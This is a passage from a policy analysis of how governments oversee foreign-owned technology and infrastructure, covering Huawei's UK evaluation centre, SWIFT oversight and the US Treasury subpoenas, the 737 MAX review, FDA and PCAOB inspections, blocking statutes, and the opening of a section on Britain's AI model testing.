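In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in Huawei's equipment for fixed-line networks, and operators had to take what the HCSEC Oversight Board called extraordinary action. Huawei patched the vulnerabilities on time, but its patch added a command that switched off other layers of protection. The board's *Annual Report 2020* called this "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC knew of no case in which anyone had exploited these flaws in Britain.

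### Limited assurance

"Limited assurance" was a judgement about whether Britain could manage the risks of Huawei's equipment over the long term. The board said that it did not describe how secure British networks were then, and that the networks were no more vulnerable than the year before. Operators had other defences, such as network designs that kept outsiders from reaching most of the equipment.

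The board could give even limited assurance only because the centre understood the defects in existing equipment fairly well. The NCSC could therefore tell Huawei how to repair a particular product if necessary, and it did so once in 2019. It could not say that it would be able to do this for new products. In 2019 the centre, with about 40 staff, had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, and it had no evidence that Huawei sold the same versions elsewhere.

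The NCSC did not believe the defects resulted from interference by the Chinese state. According to Huawei (2019), its rotating chairman, Guo Ping, went further and said the 2019 report attested that the equipment had no backdoors. The report does not support that claim, because the NCSC was explaining only the faults the centre had found, and the centre had not yet been able to match most of the code to the software in use. Whether a flaw is deliberate also matters less in practice, because a hostile state can exploit an accidental flaw as easily as a criminal can.

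### What Huawei promised and what it fixed

Huawei accepted the criticism in late 2018 and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform its software engineering. The board called this "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities", and it had reason to be sceptical. In 2010, GCHQ's technical arm had demanded better control of source code and build tools. The centre had described many of the problems in a 2016 report, but Huawei had rejected its findings. When the board asked in 2018 for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station, Huawei mostly described its existing procedures. It got four more weeks but made no substantive progress.

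Huawei did much better when the NCSC gave it a specific fault to fix. By the end of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the circuit boards that used the old operating system. They dealt with another 35 percent in 2020, despite the pandemic. A further 23 percent reached the end of their supported life, leaving a quarter still to be dealt with. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported that year, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*. But the analysts kept finding new faults of the same kinds, and the board saw no overall improvement in quality during 2020.

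The difference probably arose because repairing a product in Britain was a limited job that the centre could verify, while changing how thousands of programmers worked in China was a huge one over which the board had no authority. The board also could not threaten Huawei's sales, since it had no remit to influence what British operators bought.

The reports were still valuable. Operators used the centre's findings to protect their networks, and the law firm Skadden, in *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), called the 2019 report the most detailed public expression of concern about Huawei's security by any national government up to then. The NCSC took the discoveries as proof that the system was working. It did find faults, but the original plan had assumed that Huawei would meet ordinary industry standards, and after eight years of inspection the company still did not.

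### From agreement to statute

In January 2020, after receiving two reports that gave limited assurance, the government decided to let Huawei supply the less sensitive parts of Britain's 5G networks, up to a cap of 35 percent. In July it reversed this decision. It told operators not to buy Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of the year and gave them until the end of 2027 to remove what they already had.

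The main change was in American law. In May 2020 the United States tightened its rules to stop foreign factories from using American technology to make chips for Huawei. The NCSC feared that Huawei would redesign its products around unfamiliar components that Britain could not adequately check. This fear had a technical basis. Late in 2019 the centre had begun to examine products that Huawei had modified because of earlier sanctions, and found that it would need much more hardware analysis to reach the same confidence. But the American government and a group of Conservative MPs had also been lobbying openly for a ban, so the technical argument may not have been the only reason for the decision. The Oversight Board had no input into it.

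American sanctions had already disrupted the centre. In 2019 the United States added Huawei's British subsidiary to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. The centre was part of that subsidiary, so it had trouble obtaining test equipment. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC moved it into a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the list but which Huawei still indirectly owned.

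The centre's independence still depended on Huawei's paperwork. The letter that gave its director control over money and hiring expired on December 20, 2020, and Huawei renewed it late. That year a contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, something the board said must not happen.

Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in November 2021. It required operators to secure their networks. It also allowed ministers to designate a supplier as a national security risk and restrict how operators used its products. An operator that disobeyed could be fined up to 10 percent of its turnover. In October 2022 the government designated Huawei and sent 35 operators directions that made the 2027 deadline, previously only advisory, legally binding.

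The Act worked because the operators, their masts and their money were in Britain, although it gave Britain no power over Huawei's programmers. It also gave ministers powers designed for the purpose, whereas officials had judged the consequences of using the 1984 powers against the BT contract too serious. The government still wanted the Banbury centre to examine the Huawei equipment that remained in British networks. In 2021 the HCSEC Oversight Board reported that the NCSC considered the centre essential for managing that equipment, although operators would probably send it far fewer new products.

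## How do central banks oversee SWIFT without power over it?

Central banks have overseen SWIFT since 1998, for most of that time without binding rules to enforce. By comparison, Britain's voluntary arrangement with Huawei lasted eleven years before Parliament legislated. The SWIFT arrangement probably lasted because SWIFT's owners wanted much the same thing as the overseers, a network that does not fail. It worked badly when a problem arose that was unrelated to reliability.

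SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, is a cooperative based in La Hulpe, near Brussels, and owned by the banks and other financial firms that use it. It carries payment instructions but does not hold money. When a company in Brazil pays a supplier in Japan, its bank typically sends an instruction over SWIFT, and the banks then settle through accounts they hold with one another. In 2023 the network carried an average of 47.6 million messages a day for about 11,800 users, according to the National Bank of Belgium's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024).

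If SWIFT stopped, many banks would have no quick way to tell one another whom to pay, and a bank waiting for incoming funds might be unable to make its own payments. Thieves can also use the network to send false payment instructions, as they did in 2016 when they broke into the systems of Bangladesh's central bank and stole $81 million from its account in New York. Central banks are responsible for keeping payments flowing, so they care about SWIFT wherever it is based. But the usual rules for payment systems do not cover SWIFT, because it only carries messages.

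### How the arrangement works

The central banks of the G10 (eleven industrial countries, despite the name) and the European Central Bank (ECB) oversee SWIFT. The National Bank of Belgium leads because SWIFT is a Belgian company, which makes it foreign to the other overseers. The National Bank has a memorandum of understanding with SWIFT and a separate one with each of the other central banks.

A team at the National Bank follows SWIFT's work daily and passes information to the other overseers. In a Technical Group, specialists from the central banks examine SWIFT in detail. They report to senior officials in the Oversight Group, who decide on conclusions and recommendations. An Executive Group then takes these to SWIFT's board and managers.

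SWIFT says the overseers' usual sources include its board papers, security audits and incident reports, along with presentations by its staff. The overseers can also visit, and in 2023 they spent a week examining how SWIFT manages risks from its suppliers, such as an attacker hiding malicious code in a supplier's software update. SWIFT also helps them identify which internal documents are relevant to a question. This saves time, but overseers who rely on SWIFT to find the documents may not notice if one is missing.

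Since 2007 the overseers have assessed SWIFT against five written expectations, which cover risk management, information security, reliability, technology planning and communication with users. If SWIFT falls short, they rely mainly on "moral suasion", which means using their standing to persuade SWIFT because they cannot give it orders. They recommend a change and follow up on it. They do not certify or approve SWIFT's products, and SWIFT remains responsible for its own security.

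In 2018 the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews its members' financial systems, concluded that the arrangement had been effective but depended crucially on SWIFT's continued willingness to cooperate. If SWIFT had refused, particularly in a crisis, the Belgian authorities would have had few legal means to respond. The IMF suggested adding legal powers for cases such as SWIFT acting slowly on recommendations or reporting incidents late.

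The overseers' position is strengthened by their formal powers over many of SWIFT's owners. Bank executives fill most of the seats on SWIFT's board, and several of the overseeing central banks also supervise banks. An executive who voted to ignore a recommendation might therefore be defying their own bank's supervisor. This raises pL in the decision rule used earlier, without anyone making a threat. The benefit B is also high because SWIFT's customers want to know that someone competent is checking the network.

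The best public evidence that the arrangement works is the security programme SWIFT introduced for its users after the Bangladesh theft. Users must meet security requirements that the overseers help review every year. SWIFT told the overseers that no user had reported a fraudulent message sent over the network since the start of 2021, but this is SWIFT's own account and does not show how much the overseers contributed. The overseers had less success in getting national supervisors to use the data that banks submit under the programme.

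Outsiders cannot tell how often SWIFT resisted a recommendation, because the National Bank of Belgium publishes only a selection of the topics that overseers examined, and the memoranda keep non-public information confidential. By contrast, the board that oversaw Huawei's test centre published its criticisms every year, including the number of unsafe functions on a circuit board.

Banks in many other countries depend on SWIFT just as heavily. In 2012 the overseers set up the SWIFT Oversight Forum to share information with more central banks. SWIFT lists 15 additional members, including the central banks of China, India, Brazil and Russia. These members discuss conclusions and priorities with the G10 central banks, but the Oversight Group makes the decisions. The IMF recommended adding countries from more regions and at different stages of development to the forum, and sharing more information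 with authorities outside it.

### A law behind the persuasion

By 2024 the overseers themselves were calling for a law as a "legal backstop", because regulators had tightened the rules on cyber risk for the rest of the financial sector and none of those rules applied directly to SWIFT. Van den Heuvel (2024) introduced a bill in the Belgian parliament, *Wetsvoorstel houdende het toezicht op aanbieders van financiële berichtendiensten*, which he had drafted with the overseers' technical support. He argued that voluntary oversight had reached its limits for some financial infrastructure, though he did not accuse SWIFT of refusing anything.

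Members of the finance committee struggled to find out what problem the bill would solve. Vermeersch and Piedboeuf (2025), in *Verslag van de eerste lezing*, record that SWIFT's general counsel, Nathan Van De Velde, said the existing oversight was effective and SWIFT would behave no differently if the bill failed. He said it was not for SWIFT to judge whether the bill was good when a question about this was put to him. Committee member Vincent Van Quickenborne recalled that SWIFT had refused a request for information about Russian transactions during the war in Ukraine.

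Parliament passed the law in the spring of 2025, to take effect in early 2026. Vincent Versluys of the National Bank explains in *The 2025 Financial and Market Infrastructures and Payment Services Report* (2025) that the law turns many of the expectations into enforceable duties and gives the bank stronger powers to obtain information. The duties apply in full once SWIFT is formally designated, which the National Bank expected in 2026. The law also requires a two-tier board with independent members. SWIFT's shareholders approved one in June 2026, and the new supervisory board first met on October 6, according to Mint's *National Payments Corporation of India chief Dilip Asbe joins Swift board* (2026).

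Only the National Bank gained these powers. If the Bank of Japan wants something that SWIFT refuses, it has to persuade the National Bank to insist on it. The foreign central banks' oversight is therefore still informal, but Belgian law now backs it. Britain, by contrast, dealt with Huawei by passing legislation that governs telecom operators on its own territory.

The National Bank told the committee that the bill had little to do with personal data. Van den Heuvel also thought it unnecessary to ask the data protection authority for written advice, partly because the authority was slow. Yet the overseers had faced the most criticism over personal data.

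### The American subpoenas

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program, which used SWIFT messages to trace payments between suspected terrorists. At the time, SWIFT stored a copy of every message at two operating centres, one in the Netherlands and one in Virginia, so a payment from Brussels to Madrid left a record in the United States. The Treasury demanded records from the Virginia centre by administrative subpoena, an order that an agency can issue without first going to a judge. SWIFT handed over large batches of messages, which Treasury analysts searched for particular people and accounts. SWIFT negotiated some limits, including that searches had to concern terrorism and that its representatives could watch them.

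The Treasury issued the subpoenas under U.S. enforcement jurisdiction over records held in the country, which the *Lotus* rule allows, and SWIFT, a Belgian company, could not simply decline them. At the same time, the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, belonged to the group that oversaw SWIFT informally, by persuasion, but the United States obtained the messages only through the subpoenas.

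SWIFT told the overseeing central banks about the subpoenas in 2002. The banks did not alert the data protection authorities, and the public learned of the programme only on June 23, 2006, when American newspapers reported it.

Three days after the news broke, the National Bank of Belgium said in *Oversight of SWIFT* (2006) that the central banks overseeing SWIFT monitored it only where financial stability was at stake. The subpoenas were therefore "outside the purview" of oversight, and the overseers had no authority to approve or prohibit SWIFT's compliance. The European Central Bank (2007) added that the overseers had no authority over SWIFT's compliance with data protection law either. The ECB's president, Jean-Claude Trichet, also told the European Parliament that professional secrecy had prevented the bank from passing on what it knew.

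The Belgian privacy commission concluded in September 2006 that SWIFT had broken Belgian law by secretly sending huge amounts of personal data to the United States. SWIFT's finance chief rejected the findings before the European Parliament a week later. EDRi's *Article 29 Working Party expressed its opinion in the SWIFT case* (2006) reported that the EU's national privacy regulators sided with the commission in November, deciding that Belgian data protection law applied to SWIFT. SWIFT received no penalty. The Belgian prosecutor declined to take legal action in December, and two years later the commission closed its case with a decision much more favourable to SWIFT.

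Only the ECB had to answer for its role to a body that could judge it. The European Parliament had asked the European Data Protection Supervisor, who checks how EU institutions handle personal data, whether the ECB had been obliged to act when it learned of the transfers, according to the supervisor's *EDPS opinion on the role of the European Central Bank*. In February 2007 the supervisor, Peter Hustinx, wrote that the ECB "can not escape some responsibilities", Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor calls on ECB to take action* (2007) reported.

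Hustinx's firmest finding was that the European Central Bank (ECB), as a SWIFT customer, shared legal responsibility for the personal data in the payments it sent, according to EDRi's *European Central Bank found accountable in the SWIFT case* (2007). He also wanted data protection brought within the scope of the oversight. The ECB refused, arguing that this would not fit the way the law divided responsibilities. Nor could the bank easily stop using SWIFT. Trichet had told members of the European Parliament the day before that it had looked for alternatives and found none feasible, according to Spongenberg and Goldirova's *Europese bank vraagt VS om verklaring 'rondsnuffelen'* (2007).

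Each part of the central banks' defence is reasonable. Central banks aren't experts in privacy law, and SWIFT would share fewer incident reports if its overseers passed them on. Publicity would also have exposed a counter-terrorism programme. But together, the two arguments meant that the overseers had no duty to act on what they knew and could not tell the authorities who had that duty. An overseer with a narrow remit can therefore know about a serious problem for four years without having to account for it to anyone. A rule allowing the overseers to warn the Belgian privacy commission confidentially would have helped without making the programme public.

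The matter was arguably within the overseers' remit. In its own description of the oversight, SWIFT says that overseers may review legal risks. A company faces a considerable legal risk if it must obey an American subpoena and may break Belgian law by doing so. A court order to stop the transfers could also have disrupted the network.

### What Europe changed

As a first remedy, the US Treasury gave the EU written undertakings in 2007 about how it used the data, and the EU appointed a French judge, Jean-Louis Bruguière, to check that it kept them. SWIFT then rearranged its network so that from the end of 2009 it no longer stored messages between European countries in Virginia. The Treasury could no longer subpoena those messages there, so it needed Europe's agreement to get them.

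EU governments signed an interim agreement on November 30, 2009, one day before a new treaty gave the European Parliament a veto over such deals. Parliament rejected the agreement on February 11, 2010, by 378 votes to 196. Many members objected to the bulk transfer of data, the weak remedies for Europeans, and the way governments had bypassed Parliament. After further negotiations, Parliament approved a second agreement in July by 484 votes to 109.

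Under the second agreement, the Treasury sends each request to SWIFT with a copy to Europol, which must check that the request specifies the data, explains why the Treasury needs it and is as narrow as possible. SWIFT hands over the data only after Europol confirms this. Treasury analysts may search the data for a person only if they already have reason to link that person to terrorism. Independent overseers, one of them appointed by the European Commission, can watch the searches in Washington and block them. The two sides also review the programme from time to time.

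Europol was an awkward choice for the first check, because it can ask the Treasury for searches and benefits from the results. Its data protection watchdog, the Joint Supervisory Body, inspected the new procedure within months and reported in 2011 that the written requests were too abstract for Europol to judge whether they met the agreement's conditions. Europol had approved them anyway, relying partly on information that American officials gave orally on condition that nobody took notes, so the watchdog could not check the approvals.

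The joint review teams were more favourable, finding that the safeguards were working and that the overseers in Washington did question and block searches. The teams saw more of the programme than the watchdog did, but officials of the two parties to the agreement led them. In October 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had also been collecting SWIFT data by other means, the European Parliament voted to call for the agreement's suspension. The vote did not bind the Commission, which found no breach and kept the agreement in force.

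Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, asked Europol for a later inspection report by the Joint Supervisory Body. Europol refused, and she complained to the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, whose office investigates maladministration by EU bodies. O'Reilly asked to read the report to decide whether the refusal was justified. The US Treasury would not consent, so Europol withheld the report from her too. She closed the case in 2014 without seeing it.

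## What can the company's own government do?

When a foreign government wants to examine a company, the company's own government can invite the examination, tolerate it, attach conditions or block it. It has these choices because it controls the territory, where its officials issue the visas, hold the regulatory files and can prosecute an employee who hands over documents. Belgium let foreign central banks help oversee SWIFT, an arrangement that has lasted almost thirty years. Other host governments have been less welcoming. A host can also change its mind quickly, as the White House did in 2026 over British tests of American AI models.

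### Inviting reviewers to examine the Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one. If the pilots corrected the nose, MCAS reset after five seconds and pushed it down again. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had approved the aircraft in 2017, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing employees.

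China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did (Elias, 2021, *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*). Each country decides which aircraft may fly in its airspace, so the FAA had a practical reason to involve foreign regulators in finding out what had gone wrong. That spring it convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, with members from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, Indonesia, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Christopher Hart, a former chairman of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, led the 28 other members. None of the FAA's members had worked on approving the MAX.

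The FAA asked the team to examine how the agency had certified the MAX's flight control system and to recommend improvements. It did not ask whether the MAX was safe to fly again, and said the review would not inform that decision. The team's findings appear in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The members met three times between May and September 2019, for four weeks in total, and spent two of those weeks reviewing Boeing's records. Boeing and FAA staff also briefed them. Unlike the board that oversaw Huawei's test centre in Britain, the team did not have to agree on its recommendations, so no member could veto another's criticism.

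Most of the foreign members could not have compelled Boeing to show them anything. Their access came from Boeing's cooperation and from the FAA, which had legal power over the company.

The team found that the FAA had followed its Changed Product Rule, which lets a manufacturer modify an approved aircraft without meeting every current requirement. Some of the rules that applied to the MAX dated from 1967, when the FAA first approved the 737. Under the Changed Product Rule, the manufacturer has to reassess only the parts it has changed and the parts those changes affect. This approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover how they interacted.

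MCAS was a good example of the problem. Boeing designed it for high-speed turns, then adapted it for low speeds and made it much more aggressive, without updating all the safety documents. The description of MCAS was dropped from the draft pilots' manual during certification, so the FAA board that assessed training did not fully know what the software did. Elias reports that the FAA did not receive full details of how MCAS worked until January 2019, after the first crash.

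Four of the twelve recommendations were about rules and engineering standards. The reviewers wanted the FAA to:

- assess every change to an existing design as part of the whole aircraft
- update regulations and guidance that were out of date
- recheck whether the MAX complied with three particular regulations, and apply its guidance consistently
- make manufacturers use the industry's best methods for catching design errors.

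Another four recommendations were about how the FAA and manufacturers worked. The reviewers wanted the FAA to get involved earlier, keep track of design changes, employ enough experienced engineers to oversee Boeing, and protect Boeing's certification staff from pressure. They also asked it to promote a culture that put safety before mere compliance, and to hire more experts on how people use machines. The remaining four dealt with what happens once an aircraft is in use. They asked the FAA to bring operational experience into certification, set a documented process for deciding what pilots' manuals contain, study maintenance crews' training, and review how it responds to fatal accidents and shares what it learns with other countries.

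FAA (2022), the agency's summary of its work on returning the MAX to service, includes its reply to each of the twelve recommendations. The FAA left ten of them to future policy changes, most of which would need research and coordination with foreign regulators. It did more for the repaired aircraft itself, delegating none of the compliance findings to Boeing, bringing in human factors specialists from outside the agency, and auditing the new software jointly with the EU's regulator.

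In December 2020, Congress passed a law that adopted the review's central recommendation. It required the FAA to begin rewriting the Changed Product Rule by the end of 2022, so that the agency would assess changes from the perspective of the whole aircraft. It also prohibited undue pressure on company employees who do certification work for the FAA. Two months later, the Transportation Department's inspector general still found that "much work remains" (Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). The FAA issued its policy against interference with those employees in September 2022 (FAA, *Certification Reform Efforts*). The Changed Product Rule took longer, and Broderick reported in *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* that the agency was aiming to update it by the end of 2025.

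It is hard to say how much of this the foreign reviewers caused, because the NTSB, the inspector general and committees of both houses of Congress were investigating at the same time. The 2020 law names the joint review as one of several bodies whose advice the FAA should consider. But the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a new rule on a subject the reviewers had criticised, draws on an advisory committee's earlier work and on four NTSB recommendations that all predate the crashes. When the FAA approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, in August 2026, it credited the improvements to the 2020 law and the NTSB (FAA, 2026).

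By then the FAA was again letting Boeing do more of the checking. In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, it restored the company's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual new MAX and 787 aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). The decision covered all of Boeing's planes of both types (Scripps News, 2026, *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying planes*).

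### Tolerating inspections of drug factories

Most host governments neither organise nor prevent US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of factories in their countries. They probably tolerate the inspections because they want the exports to continue. Even a drug factory that only delays or limits an inspection can lose its American sales, because US law then treats its drugs as adulterated. A 2011 law requires the United States to refuse food from a foreign factory that does not let inspectors in, even when the host government is responsible for the refusal.

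Foreign factories have had up to 12 weeks' notice of an FDA inspection, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025), while most surprise inspections took place in the United States. Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* notes that no American statute or FDA regulation requires this notice. The FDA gave it largely for practical reasons, since an inspector coming from the United States has to arrange travel and often a visa, and may need a translator. The US Government Accountability Office told Congress in 2019 that FDA inspectors often relied on translators the factory provided, which weakens an inspection.

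A host government can slow inspections by delaying inspectors' visas, without refusing an inspection. China delayed visas for additional FDA staff in the early 2010s and agreed to issue more only after Vice President Joe Biden raised the matter in Beijing in December 2013. FDA staff based in India and China can reach factories there faster than colleagues flying from the United States, but the host government still decides how many to admit.

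The FDA began testing short-notice and unannounced inspections in India in March 2022 and in China in July 2023. By May 2024 it had made 114 pilot inspections in India, 94 of them unannounced, and 28 in China, 16 of them unannounced, according to NSF's *US FDA* (2025). About 82 percent of the pilot inspections in India were therefore unannounced, compared with 57 percent in China. On May 6, 2025, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections to other countries, saying that foreign companies should get the same scrutiny as American ones. It also planned to clarify that its investigators should refuse lodging and other travel arrangements from the companies they regulate, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Announces Expanded Use of Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025).

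Xtalks' *Unannounced FDA Inspections Expand Abroad* reports that inspectors had found more than twice as many serious deficiencies at overseas sites as at American ones, even though the overseas sites had advance notice. Some of that difference may arise because the FDA gives priority to factories it thinks are risky. But notice gives a factory time to clean up and tidy its records, so the real difference could be larger. Even when a factory gets no notice, the host government may know about the visit because it may have issued the inspector's visa.

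### Attaching conditions to audits and export checks

Companies that sell shares in the United States must publish audited accounts, and their auditors must let the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002, inspect their files. More than 50 jurisdictions accepted these inspections, but mainland China and Hong Kong did not, according to *PCAOB Agreement with China on Audit Inspections and Investigations* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. China argued that audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections infringed its sovereignty. The board therefore had power over these auditors under American law but could not use it where they worked, the limit that the *Lotus* judges described.

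In 2020 Congress required the SEC to ban trading in the shares of companies that used the affected auditors if the board found for three years in a row that China was obstructing its work. The board made its first such finding in 2021. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* (2022) put the value of the securities at risk at about $1.5 trillion.

China and the PCAOB signed a protocol on August 26, 2022. The board's *Fact Sheet* (2022) lists three main terms. The board alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors could see complete audit files and keep information they needed. They could also interview anyone involved in the audits.

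China's securities regulator described the same deal differently, saying that American inspectors would obtain the files through Chinese officials, who would also take part in the interviews. Both accounts can be true, but an auditor may speak less freely with an official from Beijing in the room. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the agreement was not public, so outsiders could not check its wording. The board's chair, Erica Williams, was also cautious, saying in *China-Based Companies* (2022) that the deal granted complete access "on paper".

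More than 30 inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. In December the board withdrew its finding of obstruction. According to a statement published by CCH, China had allowed complete inspections for the first time, but access had to continue in 2023 and beyond.

The first results came out in May 2023. The board found serious deficiencies in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC ones, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions. This does not show that the companies' accounts were wrong, and eight audits are too few to judge a whole profession, particularly since inspectors tend to pick difficult ones. Still, investors had relied on these firms' work for years before the board could inspect them properly. Later in 2023 the board fined three Chinese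 firms a total of $7.9 million, mostly over employees cheating on internal training tests.

The US Commerce Department has used a similar threat to get access to the buyers of American technology. Its officials visit foreign buyers to confirm that they exist and are using controlled goods for the declared purpose. In these visits, called end-use checks, officials might check that a chip sold for medical scanners is not being used in a missile laboratory. In China, they need the agreement of China's Commerce Ministry, whose staff accompany them.

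Under a policy the department announced in October 2022, a host government has 60 days to allow a requested check. If it does not, the department can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to obtain. After another 60 days without a check, the department can move the buyer to the much stricter Entity List. The department added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List that October. In December it removed about 25 Chinese organisations from the list after China allowed checks, and moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Russia had not allowed them.

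The policy got results in China, but it can penalise a company for a delay that the company did not cause and cannot end. The department replies that it cannot know where the goods went without a visit. The buyer's best response is to lobby its own government, which is presumably what the policy intends. The audit law works on Chinese companies in the same way.

### Blocking statutes

A host government can go further and make cooperation a crime. Article 271 of the Swiss Criminal Code punishes anyone who carries out an official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission. Switzerland introduced the rule in 1935, after Nazi agents kidnapped the journalist Berthold Jacob in Basel. It now mostly affects lawyers, bankers and investigators. Collecting evidence for a foreign authority can count as an official act even if everyone involved agrees, because the law protects Swiss sovereignty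 rather than the witness. The maximum penalty is normally three years in prison.

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court applied the article in 2021 to the head of an asset management firm who had taken client files to the United States and given them to the Justice Department. He wanted to settle his firm's exposure to American tax investigations. The court upheld his conviction, reasoning that information about third parties should have gone through official channels between the two governments. A company may therefore break Swiss law by volunteering information to a foreign government. It can ask the Swiss government for permission first, which takes time but removes the risk.

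France passed its blocking statute in 1968 and strengthened it in 1980. The law prohibits people from giving foreign authorities economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information if this would harm France's sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. It also prohibits them from seeking or supplying such information as evidence for foreign proceedings, except through a treaty or another legal channel. Violators can face six months in prison and a fine of €18,000. Since April 2022, companies have had to report foreign requests to an office in the economy ministry, which aims to tell them within a month whether the law applies.

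China has several such laws. Its securities law bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence directly in China, which is one reason the American audit inspectors needed a protocol. The Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Companies that disobey can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases, and may lose their business licences.

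These laws can leave a company unable to obey both governments. Suppose an American court orders a French manufacturer to produce engineering records held in Lyon. If the manufacturer complies, it risks prosecution in France, and if it refuses, the court can fine it or assume that the missing records were damaging. In a 1987 case involving the French company Aérospatiale, the US Supreme Court held that the French statute did not remove American courts' power to order such evidence. American courts weigh the foreign law against other considerations, including how likely the company is to be punished at home. French prosecutors had hardly ever used the statute, so American judges often gave it little weight. In the only well-known conviction, in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000.

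Informal requests create less of a bind because the company can decline. In the earlier decision rule, a blocking statute increases C, the cost of giving access. The statute may even be welcome, because an executive who wants to refuse a foreign regulator can blame the law and avoid looking uncooperative. Legislators wrote these laws mainly with courts, prosecutors and regulators in mind, so it is less clear how far they cover a foreign institute that only wants to test a product. The French wording is broad enough to cover some technical information given outside legal proceedings.

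### The source-code review that Washington did not know about

A host government can decide how to respond to an examination only if it knows about it. In October 2017, Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American company, had let a Russian firm examine ArcSight's source code in 2016. ArcSight collects alerts from across a computer network and warns analysts of possible attacks. The Pentagon used it to protect much of its network.

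To sell ArcSight to Russian public bodies, HPE needed a certificate from the Federal Service for Technical and Export Control, a Russian defence agency. The agency required a check for hidden backdoors, which a Moscow company called Echelon carried out. HPE had much the same commercial reason for opening its code as Huawei had in Britain. Reuters had reported a few months earlier that Cisco, IBM and SAP had also allowed Russian reviews. Symantec, an American security company, had stopped allowing them because it doubted that the laboratory was independent of the Russian state.

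HPE said that it supervised the review at a company site outside Russia and that no code left the premises. Reuters found no case in which the review had helped anyone attack a network. The precautions would have prevented Echelon from copying the code, but an expert can remember a weakness without copying anything. Former American intelligence officials and former ArcSight employees told Reuters that knowing about such weaknesses could help an attacker stop the system from detecting an attack. Echelon's president said that Echelon reported any vulnerabilities to the developer first and then to the Russian government.

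Congress responded in the defence authorisation act of August 2018. Section 1655 requires suppliers to tell the Pentagon if they have let certain foreign governments review the source code of products it uses or plans to buy, going back five years. This rule covers governments that the Pentagon identifies as cyber threats. For software written specifically for the Pentagon, suppliers must disclose a review by any foreign government. If the Pentagon finds a risk, it can make reducing that risk a condition of the supplier's contract.

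The act did not prohibit the reviews, so an American company could still agree to one in order to sell in Russia. It gave the Pentagon the information to decide whether to keep using the product. The Pentagon was slow to implement the disclosure duty and did not propose detailed contract rules until November 2024. The law is also narrow, because a company that sells nothing to the military would have no duty under it to tell anyone about a foreign review.

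### What a host's cooperation is worth

The ArcSight case shows that an overseer does not always need help from the company's government. A company can take source code to a laboratory abroad, or give foreign testers access over the internet, without involving its government. The overseer needs that government's help when the evidence is in places or files that the company cannot open by itself. The PCAOB had a statute and the support of investors, but it could not properly inspect Chinese audits until Beijing agreed.

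A host government that joins the work can also provide evidence about its own conduct, which it would have no reason to do if it only tolerated a visit. The 737 reviewers learned how the FAA had understood MCAS, how it staffed its Boeing office and what it had delegated. They could not have learned any of this from Boeing's records alone.

The FAA also hoped that a review with foreign members would help restore confidence in its certification, and this partly succeeded. The EU cleared the MAX in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Although China had also taken part in the review, Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023. China's separate decision suggests that the reviewers were independent, but it also shows that an agency that invites foreign regulators cannot count on their approval.

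In return for its help, the host government gains influence over what the overseer sees. The FAA did not let the joint review consider whether the MAX was safe to fly again. China placed its own officials between American inspectors and Chinese auditors. Neither restriction necessarily hid anything, but the examiners could not easily tell whether it had. Examiners may also accept a narrow remit so that the host will invite them back.

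A host government can withdraw its consent to access when relations between the two governments worsen, even if the company has done nothing wrong. In December 2022, Congress shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two, so Chinese companies could lose their American listings sooner if China again obstructed the audit inspectors.

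## How does Britain test AI models made by American companies?

AISI's tests depend on what each developer agrees to. The published agreements are vague, and the detailed terms do not appear to be public. Even so, AISI has become one of the few outside bodies that regularly examine American models before release. In July 2026, one of its tests put uninvolved people at risk.

### From Bletchley to the memoranda

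Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched the institute in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international AI summit at Bletchley Park. There, several governments and leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, backed a statement that governments should help test the most capable models before and after release. The statement had no legal force, and each company could still decide what access to give.

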